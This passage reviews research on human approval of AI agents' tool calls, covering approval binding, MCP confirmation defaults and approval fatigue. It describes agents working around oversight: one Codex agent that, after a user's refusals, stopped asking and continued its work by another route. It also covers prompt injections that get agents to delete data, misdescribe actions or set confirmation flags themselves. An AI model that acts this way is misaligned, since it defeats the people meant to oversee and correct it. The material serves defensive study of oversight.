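$$h(\Delta) = \text{SHA-256}(\text{JCS}(\Delta)),$$

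where JCS is a standard way of writing structured data so that the same content always gives the same text, and SHA-256 is a common hash function. The design has three central properties:

- **Effect binding.** If $\Delta'$ runs under an approval of $\Delta$, then $h(\Delta') = h(\Delta)$, and the user's signature covers that digest.
- **Single use.** Each approval has its own random number and expiry time, and leads to at most one execution.
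- **Trusted rendering.** The gateway computes everything on the prompt from $\Delta$, except for one box labelled as the agent's untrusted explanation. Different descriptors always produce different prompts.

When a call needs approval, the gateway stores the descriptor and gives the agent only a reference number. The user reads the prompt on a phone, which signs the digest with a passkey, a private key that the agent can't reach. The agent then repeats its request with the reference number. If the arguments are different, the gateway refuses. Otherwise, it marks the approval as used and executes its own stored copy of the call, which the agent can't edit.

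Kodathala and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them. All 53 statements came out as expected. The proofs that the person approved the action that ran depend on three assumptions: the person decides from the trusted part of the prompt, only the phone's owner can register the passkey, and the page on the phone accurately shows what the phone will sign. Dropping any one of them produced an attack. The third is necessary because a passkey device signs a digest without displaying what the digest represents.

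The experiments had no human participants. In one, Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and a prompt injection from AgentDojo, a security benchmark for agents, and had the agent misdescribe its action. A simulated approver compared the confirmation prompt with the task. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the confirmation prompt and 3% of the time with ASU's prompt. When the simulated approver instead believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, ASU's prompt was no better than the agent's, and 54% of the attacks succeeded. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. It seems best to leave the explanation out, or at least to hide it until the user asks.

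The researchers also gave the prompts to 15 language models, which some products already use as approvers. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read ASU's prompt. They also refused 16% of harmless requests with ASU's prompt and none with the agent's description. Most of these refusals cited dummy text in the test messages, and without those refusals the rate would have been about 2%.

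The gateway adds about 3.5 milliseconds to a call that needs approval, not counting the network or the person's time. Approving on a phone is a larger inconvenience, and it made no measurable difference compared with showing the same prompt on the agent's own machine. This was almost inevitable, because no experiment tampered with that machine's display. The phone is worth the trouble if the machine may be compromised, or if someone else will later need proof of the approval.

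Many products could bind approvals to actions without the phone. Kodathala and colleagues tested eight approval mechanisms in agent frameworks for this binding, and three passed. One of these, in OpenAI's Agents SDK, rejects a resumed run whose arguments have changed. Limiting an approval to a single use takes more care. If the record of a used approval is part of the run's saved state, restoring an older save makes the approval usable again, so the record should be kept outside that state. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a proposal, not yet a standard, adds that single use holds only among systems that share one record of used approvals. Two gateways with separate records could each accept the same approval once.

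### Sending Dana a report

Suppose Ana tells her agent to email the weekly report to her colleague Dana. The agent calls `send_email`, and the host prompts Ana. Her approval should cover these fields (the values are fictional):

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Tool | `send_email` on the company's mail server, with the hash of its definition |
| Sender | ana@example.com |
| Recipients | To: dana@example.com. Copy: none. Blind copy: none |
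| Subject and body | The full text |
| Attachment | `/home/ana/reports/week48.pdf`, with a hash of the file's contents |
| Context | Ana's user account and the current session |
| Approval | Number 4471, valid for ten minutes, one use |

Most of these fields are in ASU's descriptor, but the two hashes are additions. Kodathala and colleagues describe how to resolve a file's path, but a path identifies only a location, and the file there can change. Ana needs to see every recipient, the text and the file's name, preferably with a way to open the file, but she doesn't need to see the hashes.

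Several things might happen after she approves:

| Later change | Is the approval still valid? |
|---|---|
| The agent adds a blind copy | No, the recipients differ |
| The agent rewords the body | No, the text differs |
| The agent writes `Dana@Example.com` | Yes, the standard form ignores capitals in addresses |
| The agent gives a shorter path to the same file | Yes, both resolve to the same full path |
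| Someone saves a new report under the old name | No, but only because the approval includes the contents hash |
| The agent changes its explanation | Yes, the explanation isn't part of the call |
| The agent tries to send the email twice | Not for the second email |
| The agent resumes after an hour | No, the approval has expired |

The report could still change between the last check and the sending. The host can avoid sending a changed version by copying the file when Ana approves and attaching that copy, just as ASU executes a stored call.

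A system that compares fewer fields causes fewer needless refusals but misses more changes. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built trusted rendering into a browser that an agent controls. The browser reads the pending action from the web page's form, shows it outside the page, and checks the request again as it leaves. In tests of 24 scenarios with a simulated approver, attacks succeeded at least 68% of the time without the system and never with it. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks, and the system wrongly blocked none. But the final check compares only the type of action, its destination, the recipient and the amount, which is adequate for a payment but would let a different attachment through in Ana's case.

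### When the facts around the call change

Suppose Dana leaves the project before the email goes out and should no longer receive its reports. The fields in Ana's approval haven't changed, so the digest still matches and the host sends the report. To catch this, the host has to recheck the relevant facts just before sending.

Checking whether the underlying record has a new version number can void approvals unnecessarily. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data snapshot that an agent wants to put into use. A routine audit note and a failed validation both change the snapshot's version, but only the failed validation makes it unsafe to use. Checking the condition itself, here whether the snapshot is still valid, distinguishes them. For Ana's email, the host should check whether Dana is still on the project, not whether anyone has edited the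 staff directory. Somebody has to write that condition in advance, which is harder than comparing two version numbers.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested checks of this kind on three systems, with 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised writes. Two versions that checked authority again at the moment of writing blocked every unauthorised write and allowed every authorised one. The other two versions allowed 12 and 9 of the unauthorised writes. The popular agent framework LangChain doesn't make this check by default. It shows the state at the time the model requests the write, accepts the approval later, and then runs the write without checking again.

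### What binding can't do

None of this ensures that Ana understands what she approves. If the report contains salaries that Dana shouldn't see, the email still leaks them even if the prompt is accurate and the digest matches. Weng states that the guarantee covers what the prompt shows, not whether the person understands it.

Harm can also build up over several calls that each look fine. Ana might approve an edit that copies salary figures into the report and, an hour later, approve sending the report to a client. Both prompts are accurate, but neither shows that the salaries will leave the company. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a display for such cases called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which tracks where data came from and shows the consequence of the pending action first. Reviewers approved fewer unsafe actions, understood more and decided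 faster with the ledger than with a log of the same evidence, although the sample was too small to be sure of the difference in approvals.

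## How often does the software ask a person at all?

Most open-source software that connects agents to tools doesn't ask a person for approval by default. Yao and colleagues measured this in November 2026 by reading the source code of servers and hosts. They estimated how many servers ask a person to confirm destructive calls and traced how hosts handle those calls. They then combined the results, because a person sees the call if either side asks.

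### What servers do before a destructive call

The official registry led them to 17,554 public repositories in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. They took the 200 with the most GitHub stars and 800 others at random, and ran a program over the code to flag tools that looked destructive. Two language models from different companies then read 366 of the flagged tools, neither seeing the other's labels, and a third model settled disagreements. The models judged 269 tools destructive and assigned each one to a tier according to the server's default behaviour:

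| Tier | What the server does before a destructive call | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, and the tool has no "destructive" label | 70% |
| T1 | Labels the tool destructive but never asks | 20% |
| T2 | Requires a flag or token that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise runs | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

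The main result for servers is that an estimated 90% of destructive tools (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%) are T0 or T1, which means they have no confirmation on the server's side. The label on a T1 tool helps only if the host acts on it.

T2 covers parameters such as `confirm=true`. In a server that cappylab documents, a host that supports elicitation can ask the user to confirm. On other hosts, once the operator has turned off the server's dry-run mode, the agent only has to pass `__confirm: true`, and the server's refusal message includes that instruction.

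The shares are weighted, because the sample contains far more popular repositories than the registry does. Each flagged tool that the models read counts as

$$W = r \times \frac{F}{m}$$

flagged tools across the 17,554 repositories. The tool belongs to a group of $F$ similar flagged tools, of which the models read $m$. The factor $r$ is the number of repositories that each sampled one represents: 1 for the 200 popular repositories and about 21.7 for the other 800. Among flagged tools, a tier's share is the sum of $W$ over its destructive tools, divided by the sum over all destructive tools.

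However, the program missed most destructive tools. When the models listed every tool in 40 of the repositories, they found 319 destructive ones, of which the program had flagged only 54. None of the other 265 required an answer from a person. Yao and colleagues added these to the estimate, so the 90% depends heavily on those 40 repositories. The estimate is still fairly stable, between 87% and 91% whichever single repository they left out. The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain, with an interval of 43% to 88% for T0 alone.

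AI models did most of the labelling. Two people checked 60 tools without seeing the models' labels and chose the same tier for 58. They disagreed with the models more often about whether a tool was destructive, differing on five of the 56 tools they felt sure about. The models had called all five destructive, but the people considered them reversible or harmless, such as a tool that renames a project. The models therefore probably overcount destructive tools a little, but their tiers look sound.

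Very few servers use elicitation. Of the 1,000 repositories, 36 mention it, and 19 contain tools that by default ask the user before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question, 38 of these 168 tools refuse to run, 30 run anyway, and 100 accept a flag from the model instead of the user's answer.

### What hosts do with the call

On the other side, Yao and colleagues chose 41 popular open-source hosts. Twenty-five are applications, and 16 are software development kits (SDKs), the libraries from which programmers build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced what happens to an ordinary MCP call in a fresh installation. A second agent from another company retraced 20 of the hosts and reached the same outcome each time. Grouped by type, their list divides sharply:

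| Type of host | Prompts | Decides from labels | A model decides | No approval step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents for the command line or editor (11) | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Chat, workflow and other applications (14) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| SDKs (16) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

Most coding agents have some check. Among the other applications, only Jan, a chat program, prompts by default, while LibreChat, Open WebUI, n8n and Dify forward the call without asking. Some hosts in the last column have narrower checks. LobeHub, for example, prompts for blacklisted shell commands and for access to credential files. An ordinary deletion on a server the user has added, however, runs without a prompt.

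Seven of the SDKs offer an approval option that the programmer can turn on. Five offer a general hook for inserting code that runs before each call, and four offer neither. A "destructive" label had no effect in 39 of the 41 hosts, which either prompted anyway or ignored the label.

These are defaults, and a working installation may ask more or less often. A company may have turned approval on, or a developer may have clicked "always allow" on the first day.

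Yao and colleagues also ran seven of the hosts against their notes server. The coding agent opencode and four SDKs deleted the note without asking, while Crush and Codex CLI, with a user present, showed a prompt first. The results matched the source code, except that the released version of opencode couldn't relay a server's question, although the code they had read could.

The injection runs on the same four SDKs give an idea of what can happen without a prompt. Four low-cost models carried out the injected deletion in 479 of 960 runs. GPT-4o mini did so in 215 of its 240 runs and Gemma 4 26B in 10, while a fifth model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did. The choice of SDK made little difference, as each SDK had between 105 and 126 deletions.

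A confirmation flag that the model can set gave only slight protection. The four models deleted the extra note in 180 of 320 runs on the server without a flag, and in 127 of 320 on the server that required `confirm=true`, even though the injected text never mentioned the flag. DeepSeek's model resisted the injection, but in 135 of 160 runs it set the flag on its first call for the requested deletion, before the server had asked for it. Stronger models may resist injections more often, but these SDKs add no other protection by default.

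### One server on four hosts

Harness, which sells software for building and releasing programs, offers an MCP server with both kinds of fallback. According to Harness' *Approvals and safety*, the server's create, update, execute and delete tools all ask the user through elicitation. Someone who connects the server to LibreChat would not see those questions by default, because LibreChat doesn't relay them, and LibreChat wouldn't show its own prompt before MCP calls either.

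1. LibreChat connects without declaring support for elicitation.
2. The model calls `harness_update` to change a release process. LibreChat has no approval step, so it forwards the call.
3. The server would normally ask the user now, but it can't send the question to this host.
4. It fails open. The update runs, possibly overwriting a process that worked, and nobody has approved it.
5. The model next calls `harness_delete`, and LibreChat forwards that too.
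6. This time the server fails closed. It refuses, and nothing changes.

Refusing is safer, but it also blocks users who do want the deletion. To get around this, the operator could set `HARNESS_AUTO_APPROVE_RISK=all`, which turns off confirmation for every operation and would leave less protection than before. Harness states at the top of its page that the server stops an operation when it can't get confirmation, but explains further down that on hosts like LibreChat this applies only to deletion.

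The same two calls turn out differently on other hosts. These outcomes follow from Harness's description and Yao and colleagues' list of defaults:

| Host | Prompts by itself | Relays the server's question | `harness_update` | `harness_delete` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibreChat | No | No | Runs, nobody asked | Refused |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | No | Runs after one approval | Refused, even if the user approves |
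| Goose | No | Yes | Runs after one approval | Runs after one approval |
| VS Code | Yes | Yes | Runs after two approvals | Runs after two approvals |

Only on Goose do both calls run after a single approval each. Gemini CLI's user approves a deletion that the server then blocks.

### Why neither side asks

Server and host developers mostly expect each other to handle confirmation, and both have fair reasons. A server developer who adds a prompt can't tell whether the host has just shown the same one. The QGIS server's changelog on the QGIS plugin site (2026) records that version 0.11.0, in August, turned off the server's own confirmation by default so that destructive tools would no longer prompt twice. This makes sense for VS Code users, but it leaves LibreChat users with no prompt by default.

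SDK makers leave approval prompts to whoever builds the application, since an SDK may have no screen to show them on. The programmer then has to know that approval is off, and some software has no place to add it. *Vetoable AgentToolPreExecuteEvent and annotation-driven pre-tool confirmation via elicitation*, a proposal for the website-building system Drupal, notes that MCP treats confirmation as the host's duty. Drupal's agent software sends out a signal just before each tool runs, but other code can only observe the signal, not stop the call. A developer who wants the agent to ask for confirmation before deleting ten entries has to maintain a modified copy of the agent's main loop.

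### Tools and hosts in combination

To estimate how often these gaps coincide, Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out what would happen under default settings:

| Outcome for a destructive tool | 25 applications | All 41 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| The host prompts | 31.9% | 19.5% |
| The server asks through the host | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| The server asks in another way, such as on a web page | 0.9% | 1.1% |
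| The server refuses | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| The host's model decides | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| The call runs with no approval step | 60.7% | 74.9% |

The last row mostly reflects the hosts, because servers contribute so little to it. Sixteen of the 25 applications (64%) have no approval step, which is only slightly above the 60.7% in that row. The 60.7% therefore depends heavily on which hosts are in the list.

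Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, lowers the applications' figure from 60.7% to 47.5%. If those seven had let no destructive call through unapproved, the figure would have been 47.4%, so by default they must block or ask about nearly every such call. But Yao and colleagues relied on documentation for these seven, and a product can behave differently from its description, as Michael and Roesner's test of Claude's email drafts showed.

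The 60.7% is also a share of pairs, not of calls. Every host has equal weight in the calculation, though VS Code may well handle more calls in a day than several of the smaller hosts do in a month. A deletion tool that nobody uses can count as much as one that thousands of agents use. The figure is a reasonable measure of how much of the available software lacks a check, but it isn't the chance that the next deletion will go unapproved.

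### What different defaults would change

Yao and colleagues recalculated the pairs under three changes. The figures below are for the 25 applications. The last column covers tools the program flagged and the models then classified as harmless.

| Default | Destructive, runs unapproved | Destructive, server refuses | Harmless, user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
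| Every host prompts unless the tool's labels mark it safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Adding elicitation support to every client would change little, because hardly any servers send questions for users to answer. It would still fix Gemini CLI's problem with the Harness server.

Making every destructive tool fail closed would stop unapproved calls but make most of the tools useless. In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts, the server would refuse a call that the user had approved. Yao and colleagues suggest that MCP let a host declare that it obtains human approval, so that servers need to refuse only where nobody was asked. An honest server would have to trust that declaration, much as a host now has to trust a server's labels.

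Prompting unless the labels mark a tool as safe helps by far the most. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that their servers label read-only or non-destructive. This is probably too low for the whole registry, since adding the tools the program missed raises the figure for all hosts to at least 10.6%. A stricter host could skip the prompt only for tools labelled read-only, so that it also prompts for tools wrongly labelled non-destructive.

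The price is many more prompts for harmless actions, and the benefit depends on whether people still read them. How many more depends on how many tools have labels, and researchers have found very different rates:

| Study and sample | Tools | No labels |
|---|---|---|
| Afsar, random local servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Trofimov and Novikov, remote servers | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
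| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* | 1,856 | 82.5% |

The choice of servers explains much of the spread. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 local servers from the official registry and tried each one once, without repairs or passwords, and only 195 connected. An earlier hand-picked set of well-known servers gave 41.5% without labels, so studies of popular servers can make labelling look more common than it is. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, queried remote servers instead, and one publisher that fills in all four labels supplied 45% of their tools. The highest rate of tools without labels, in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), comes from a collection in which 325 of 1,856 tools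 had labels.

Afsar also found that of the 194 working servers with at least one tool, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. Under the proposed default, a host would prompt for every call to those 122 servers, including calls that only read data. A developer who uses one of them all day would soon look for the "always allow" button. The prompts would also give server authors a reason to add labels. That could reduce the interruptions, but careless labels would let more destructive calls through.

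### Why other counts differ

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) found that 37.2% of 1,723 applications on GitHub have a step that blocks a call until the user approves it. Eight of Yao and colleagues' 25 applications (32%) have a rule-based prompt by default. These similar figures measure different things, because Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step anywhere in the code, whether or not a new user would see it. They also included any project with at least ten stars, and about a fifth of their applications are tools for building or testing AI systems.

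The desktop program 5ire shows how much the definition can matter. Majeed and colleagues say it asks before each tool call and lets the user allow the tool once, always or never. Yao and colleagues list it as having no approval step by default. Either the feature is off in a fresh installation, the teams read different versions, or one of them made a mistake.

Majeed and colleagues also used a language model to label the code. Its labels matched their own in 96.5% of the cases they checked across 30 random applications, excluding those where the model was unsure. That is accurate enough to support the broad pattern that developers prefer lists to prompts. In 77.2% of all the applications studied, the user can enable or disable servers or tools in advance, which amounts to a simple trust registry. A fifth have neither such a list nor an approval step.

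*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results for coding agents. It examined 40 and confirmed that 30 have a mode that skips some or all confirmations, but in 26 of those the mode is off until the user turns it on. Coding agents were also the most cautious group in Yao and colleagues' list, so part of the difference between the two studies comes from leaving out chat programs and SDKs.

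The two studies still conflict over individual products. Zhu and colleagues rate the mode that skips confirmations as off by default in Cline, Kilo Code and opencode, while Yao and colleagues found no approval step for MCP calls in any of the three. Both can be right, because Zhu and colleagues' rating covers confirmations of every kind, and a coding agent may ask before it runs a shell command but forward a call to an outside server without asking. A developer who sees prompts for shell commands could easily assume that MCP calls get them too. Zhu and colleagues couldn't settle 53% of their ratings for closed-source products, which are harder to judge from outside.

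Zhu and colleagues then tested six coding agents with and without confirmations, on tasks in which planted material called for harmful extra steps. With confirmations skipped, 95.6% of the checks for harmful effects were positive, compared with 29.2% when the agents had to request permission. The agents also met more of the legitimate requirements without confirmations, 95.4% against 77.1%. Another language model answered the permission requests, so the 29.2% depends on that model's judgement and can't be taken as the rate for a human developer.

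## Do people stop dangerous actions when they are asked?

In the most direct test so far, most people did not stop a dangerous action when asked to approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 testers whom the company hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused.

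Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These are the two values of $d$ used earlier to calculate when asking is worthwhile.

### How much the experiment shows

Sampling error is small. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 11.6% to 15.8%, so any serious doubt has to be about the set-up.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the figure to justify a new default called auto mode, in which a model reviews commands in the user's place, and it reported that this reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The research vendor recorded the testers' answers, which makes a miscount less likely. But Anthropic's article doesn't list the planted commands, so readers can't check the company's description of them as "clearly dangerous". Most programmers would recognise a command that erases their home directory,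 but many might miss one that sends a settings file to an unfamiliar web address.

The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and some may have approved the command because they thought it couldn't hurt anyone. Salerno and colleagues surveyed software practitioners, and 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. This difference is probably the best reason to expect developers to do better on their own machines than the testers did.

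Other conditions should have raised the rate. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. The planted command probably had little to do with their work at the time, so it should have stood out.

Anthropic didn't tell the testers which behaviour it was measuring. This strengthens the design, because testers who knew would have watched for the planted command, and developers at work get no such warning.

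It is less clear who the testers were. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its text but developers in its chart caption. Someone who rarely uses a command line could read the prompt attentively and still not recognise the danger, so the 13.6% reflects skill as well as attention.

The fall from 17% to 5% is less reliable than the overall rate because each tester met only one planted command, so it compares different people rather than the same people over time. Anthropic doesn't report whether it assigned the position of the planted prompt at random. If it didn't, the late group may contain more people who click quickly, since they get through 50 prompts sooner. Fatigue is still the more likely explanation for most of the drop, given its size.

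Published criticism of this part of the work has been mild. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that "Confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. Willison had doubts about the automatic reviewer, above all about its resistance to prompt injection, and wanted more independent confirmation of that resistance. Anthropic had already conceded in an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that averages don't describe everyone, and that handing the decision to its classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

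The 13.6% rate may not hold for developers working on their own projects, but their rate would have to be nearly four times as high for prompts to stop half of the dangerous commands.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts; it earlier reported 93%. Anthropic thinks the high rate suggests that many people click by reflex, but adds that most of the prompts are probably for safe commands.

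That qualification matters a great deal. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is for a harmful call, as in the earlier calculation, and consider four imaginary reviewers who each answer 10,000 prompts:

| Reviewer | The harmful call | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | Runs | 100% |
| Stops the harmful call and nothing else | Stopped | 99.99% |
| Refuses 3% of prompts at random | Almost certainly runs | 97% |
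| Stops the harmful call and 299 harmless calls that aren't wanted | Stopped | 97% |

The last two reviewers have the same approval rate, although one pays no attention and the other is perfect. In general, if $p$ is the share of prompts that are harmful, $d$ the chance that the person refuses a harmful call and $f$ the chance that they refuse a harmless one, then

$$\text{refusal rate} = p\,d + (1-p)\,f.$$

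When $p$ is tiny, the first term is close to zero and the refusal rate is close to $f$. An approval rate therefore measures how often people turn down harmless calls and contains almost no information about $d$. To measure $d$, someone has to plant harmful calls, as Anthropic did.

Anthropic's article doesn't give the testers' refusal rate for harmless commands, but the usage data can stand in for it. If the testers' rate was near the 3% seen in ordinary use, they refused the dangerous command about four and a half times as often as a routine one, so they weren't approving commands blindly. After 50 prompts, testers refused the dangerous command 5% of the time, less than twice the routine rate. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different people.

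The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Refusals fell by more than half, which could mean that users are tiring of the prompts or that newer models propose fewer unwanted commands.

Code review data are similarly hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code changes on GitHub in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. This could mean that the reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more, that a growing workload pushed them towards approval, or that they had stopped looking closely.

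To distinguish habit from justified trust, Yu and colleagues also measured reviewers' effort. Comments on individual lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of the reviews, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues consider this more consistent with habit, but the inference is weakened because better code also needs fewer comments, and they didn't measure code quality. Their comparison with human-written code is more useful because it shows that reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient about everything. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period.

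*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests other signs that a company could monitor: review times that drop while approval rates stay constant, review times that don't grow as the agent's operations become more complex, and people who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The first sign seems less informative than the other two, since people also get faster at a task as they get better at it.

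Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more. That may be true, but a plan also contains many choices to disagree with, and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for changes. The 39% rejection rate does show that these users don't approve everything they are shown.

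### Fatigue, and the ways around it

Approval fatigue has two effects. People may pay less attention to each prompt, or they may arrange not to see prompts at all.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates the loss of attention with two imaginary guards, programs that decide when to ask a person for approval. Guard A asks five times a day and Guard B five hundred times. Guard A's reviewer reads every request, while Guard B's is so used to approving that they let a malicious action through. These results come from modelling, not tests on people, but Anthropic's rates allow a rough check. If a person stops 17% of dangerous commands during the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, Guard B's reviewer stops about 6% of those that arrive at a random point in the day, compared with 17% of those Guard A asks its reviewer about.

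But Guard A lets far more calls through without asking. It comes out ahead only if it asks about at least about 36% of dangerous commands, whereas picking calls at random would catch 1% of them. Cutting the number of prompts therefore helps only if the host has a reasonably good way to choose which calls to ask about.

Many users avoid prompts altogether. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule by hand that lets shell commands run without asking. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because an interpreter can run any program. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote rules wrote very broad ones, but if they are shares of those with a rule, about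 half did. Also, 62% of users had either turned prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for the shell.

A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. If dangerous commands occur equally often in all sessions, and people stop 13.6% of those they are asked about, prompts would stop at most about 10% of all dangerous commands.

People who turn off prompts don't necessarily stop supervising. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, on another Anthropic study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users grant more freedom. According to the Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the same study, experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.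 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes this to mean that oversight changes form as people gain experience rather than disappearing.

Watching an agent and interrupting it is a sensible way to catch it heading in the wrong direction, but a poor defence against a single fast, irreversible action. The deletion at PocketOS, for example, finished before anyone could have interrupted the agent.

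### What developers say they do

Salerno and colleagues put their questions about handling permission requests to 107 of the practitioners they surveyed, who could choose several answers:

| Answer | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Reads requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Checks the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| Focuses on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
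| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |

People stopped a planted command only 13.6% of the time. That share would be far higher if the 47.7% who say they read carefully also recognised danger. The artificial setting of Anthropic's experiment may explain some of the gap. People also tend to overrate their own diligence, which probably explains some of it too. Salerno and colleagues think the true share who have become less careful is higher than 33.6%. People can also read a command without understanding what it will do.

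The 18 interviews in the same study help explain why attention drops. One practitioner said that reading and approving every request "really is exhausting". Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast agent, and a third had seen the same kind of request so often that they stopped caring. Deadlines also reduced attention.

People check more carefully when the risk is higher. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which also draws on interviews, found that people adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Checking less can therefore be a reasonable decision about where to put effort. But some participants described approving actions and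 repeatedly asking for fixes, checking only whether the final result worked.

When Salerno and colleagues asked respondents what they would never grant an agent, 61.7% named access to sensitive data, 58.9% email or other personal information, and 56.1% root access, which gives a program complete control of the computer. Only 23.4% would never let an agent delete files, although 69.2% are less likely to approve a deletion than other requests. Almost all respondents (98.1%) are more comfortable with read-only access, although it can still lead to a data leak.

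Refusing a request doesn't always stop an agent from pursuing the same goal. One interviewee was using Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask first, and refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking and continued its work another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues suggest that hosts let people distinguish between refusing one action, such as "don't read my password file", and ruling out a whole approach, such as "don't do anything that needs my password".

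In a larger survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) compared how carefully developers review an agent's code with how carefully they review its actions. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing bots, duplicates and implausibly fast responses. The survey covered seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, and 64% of the developers often approved at least one type without close review. The rate was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest.

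The difference between 61% and 67% is too small to distinguish from chance. Samples of this size could miss a real difference, so the survey doesn't prove that careful reviewers are no better at judging actions. It does show that many people who carefully read an agent's code give little scrutiny to the commands it runs before approving them. They could miss a dangerous action, since a command that copies a password elsewhere may never appear in the code.

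Developers who had heard about the risks tended to review agents' actions less carefully. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more prompts without reading them. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less close review than others for six of the seven types of action. A survey can't establish why these groups were less careful. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees reported the opposite, having become more cautious after reading "horror stories". Still, these findings give little support to the idea that a company can fix approval fatigue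 with warnings and training.

Results outside software development are no more encouraging. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated agent and explicitly approved most of its overreaching actions.

### When the prompt can't be judged

Even an attentive person can't stop a dangerous action if the prompt doesn't reveal the danger. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of software vulnerabilities. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe actual harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 point out a weakness. Zhong and colleagues labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

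The user's review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run without asking or had approved everything automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. A few reports belong to both groups.

One of their examples is a prompt from Codex. The user had asked the agent to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file called `foo`, one folder up. The prompt showed a shell script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error message if it didn't, made the replacement and then searched the file for both words. Only one part of the script changed anything:

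`sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo`

The user had to find this part among the others and know that `sed -i` edits a file in place. The prompt could have described the effect in one line, with the file's full path and its text before and after the change. The action in this example was harmless, but a harmful one could look much the same.

Short commands that start a long script cause the same problem, and an ordinary build command can too if an attacker has tampered with a package it uses.

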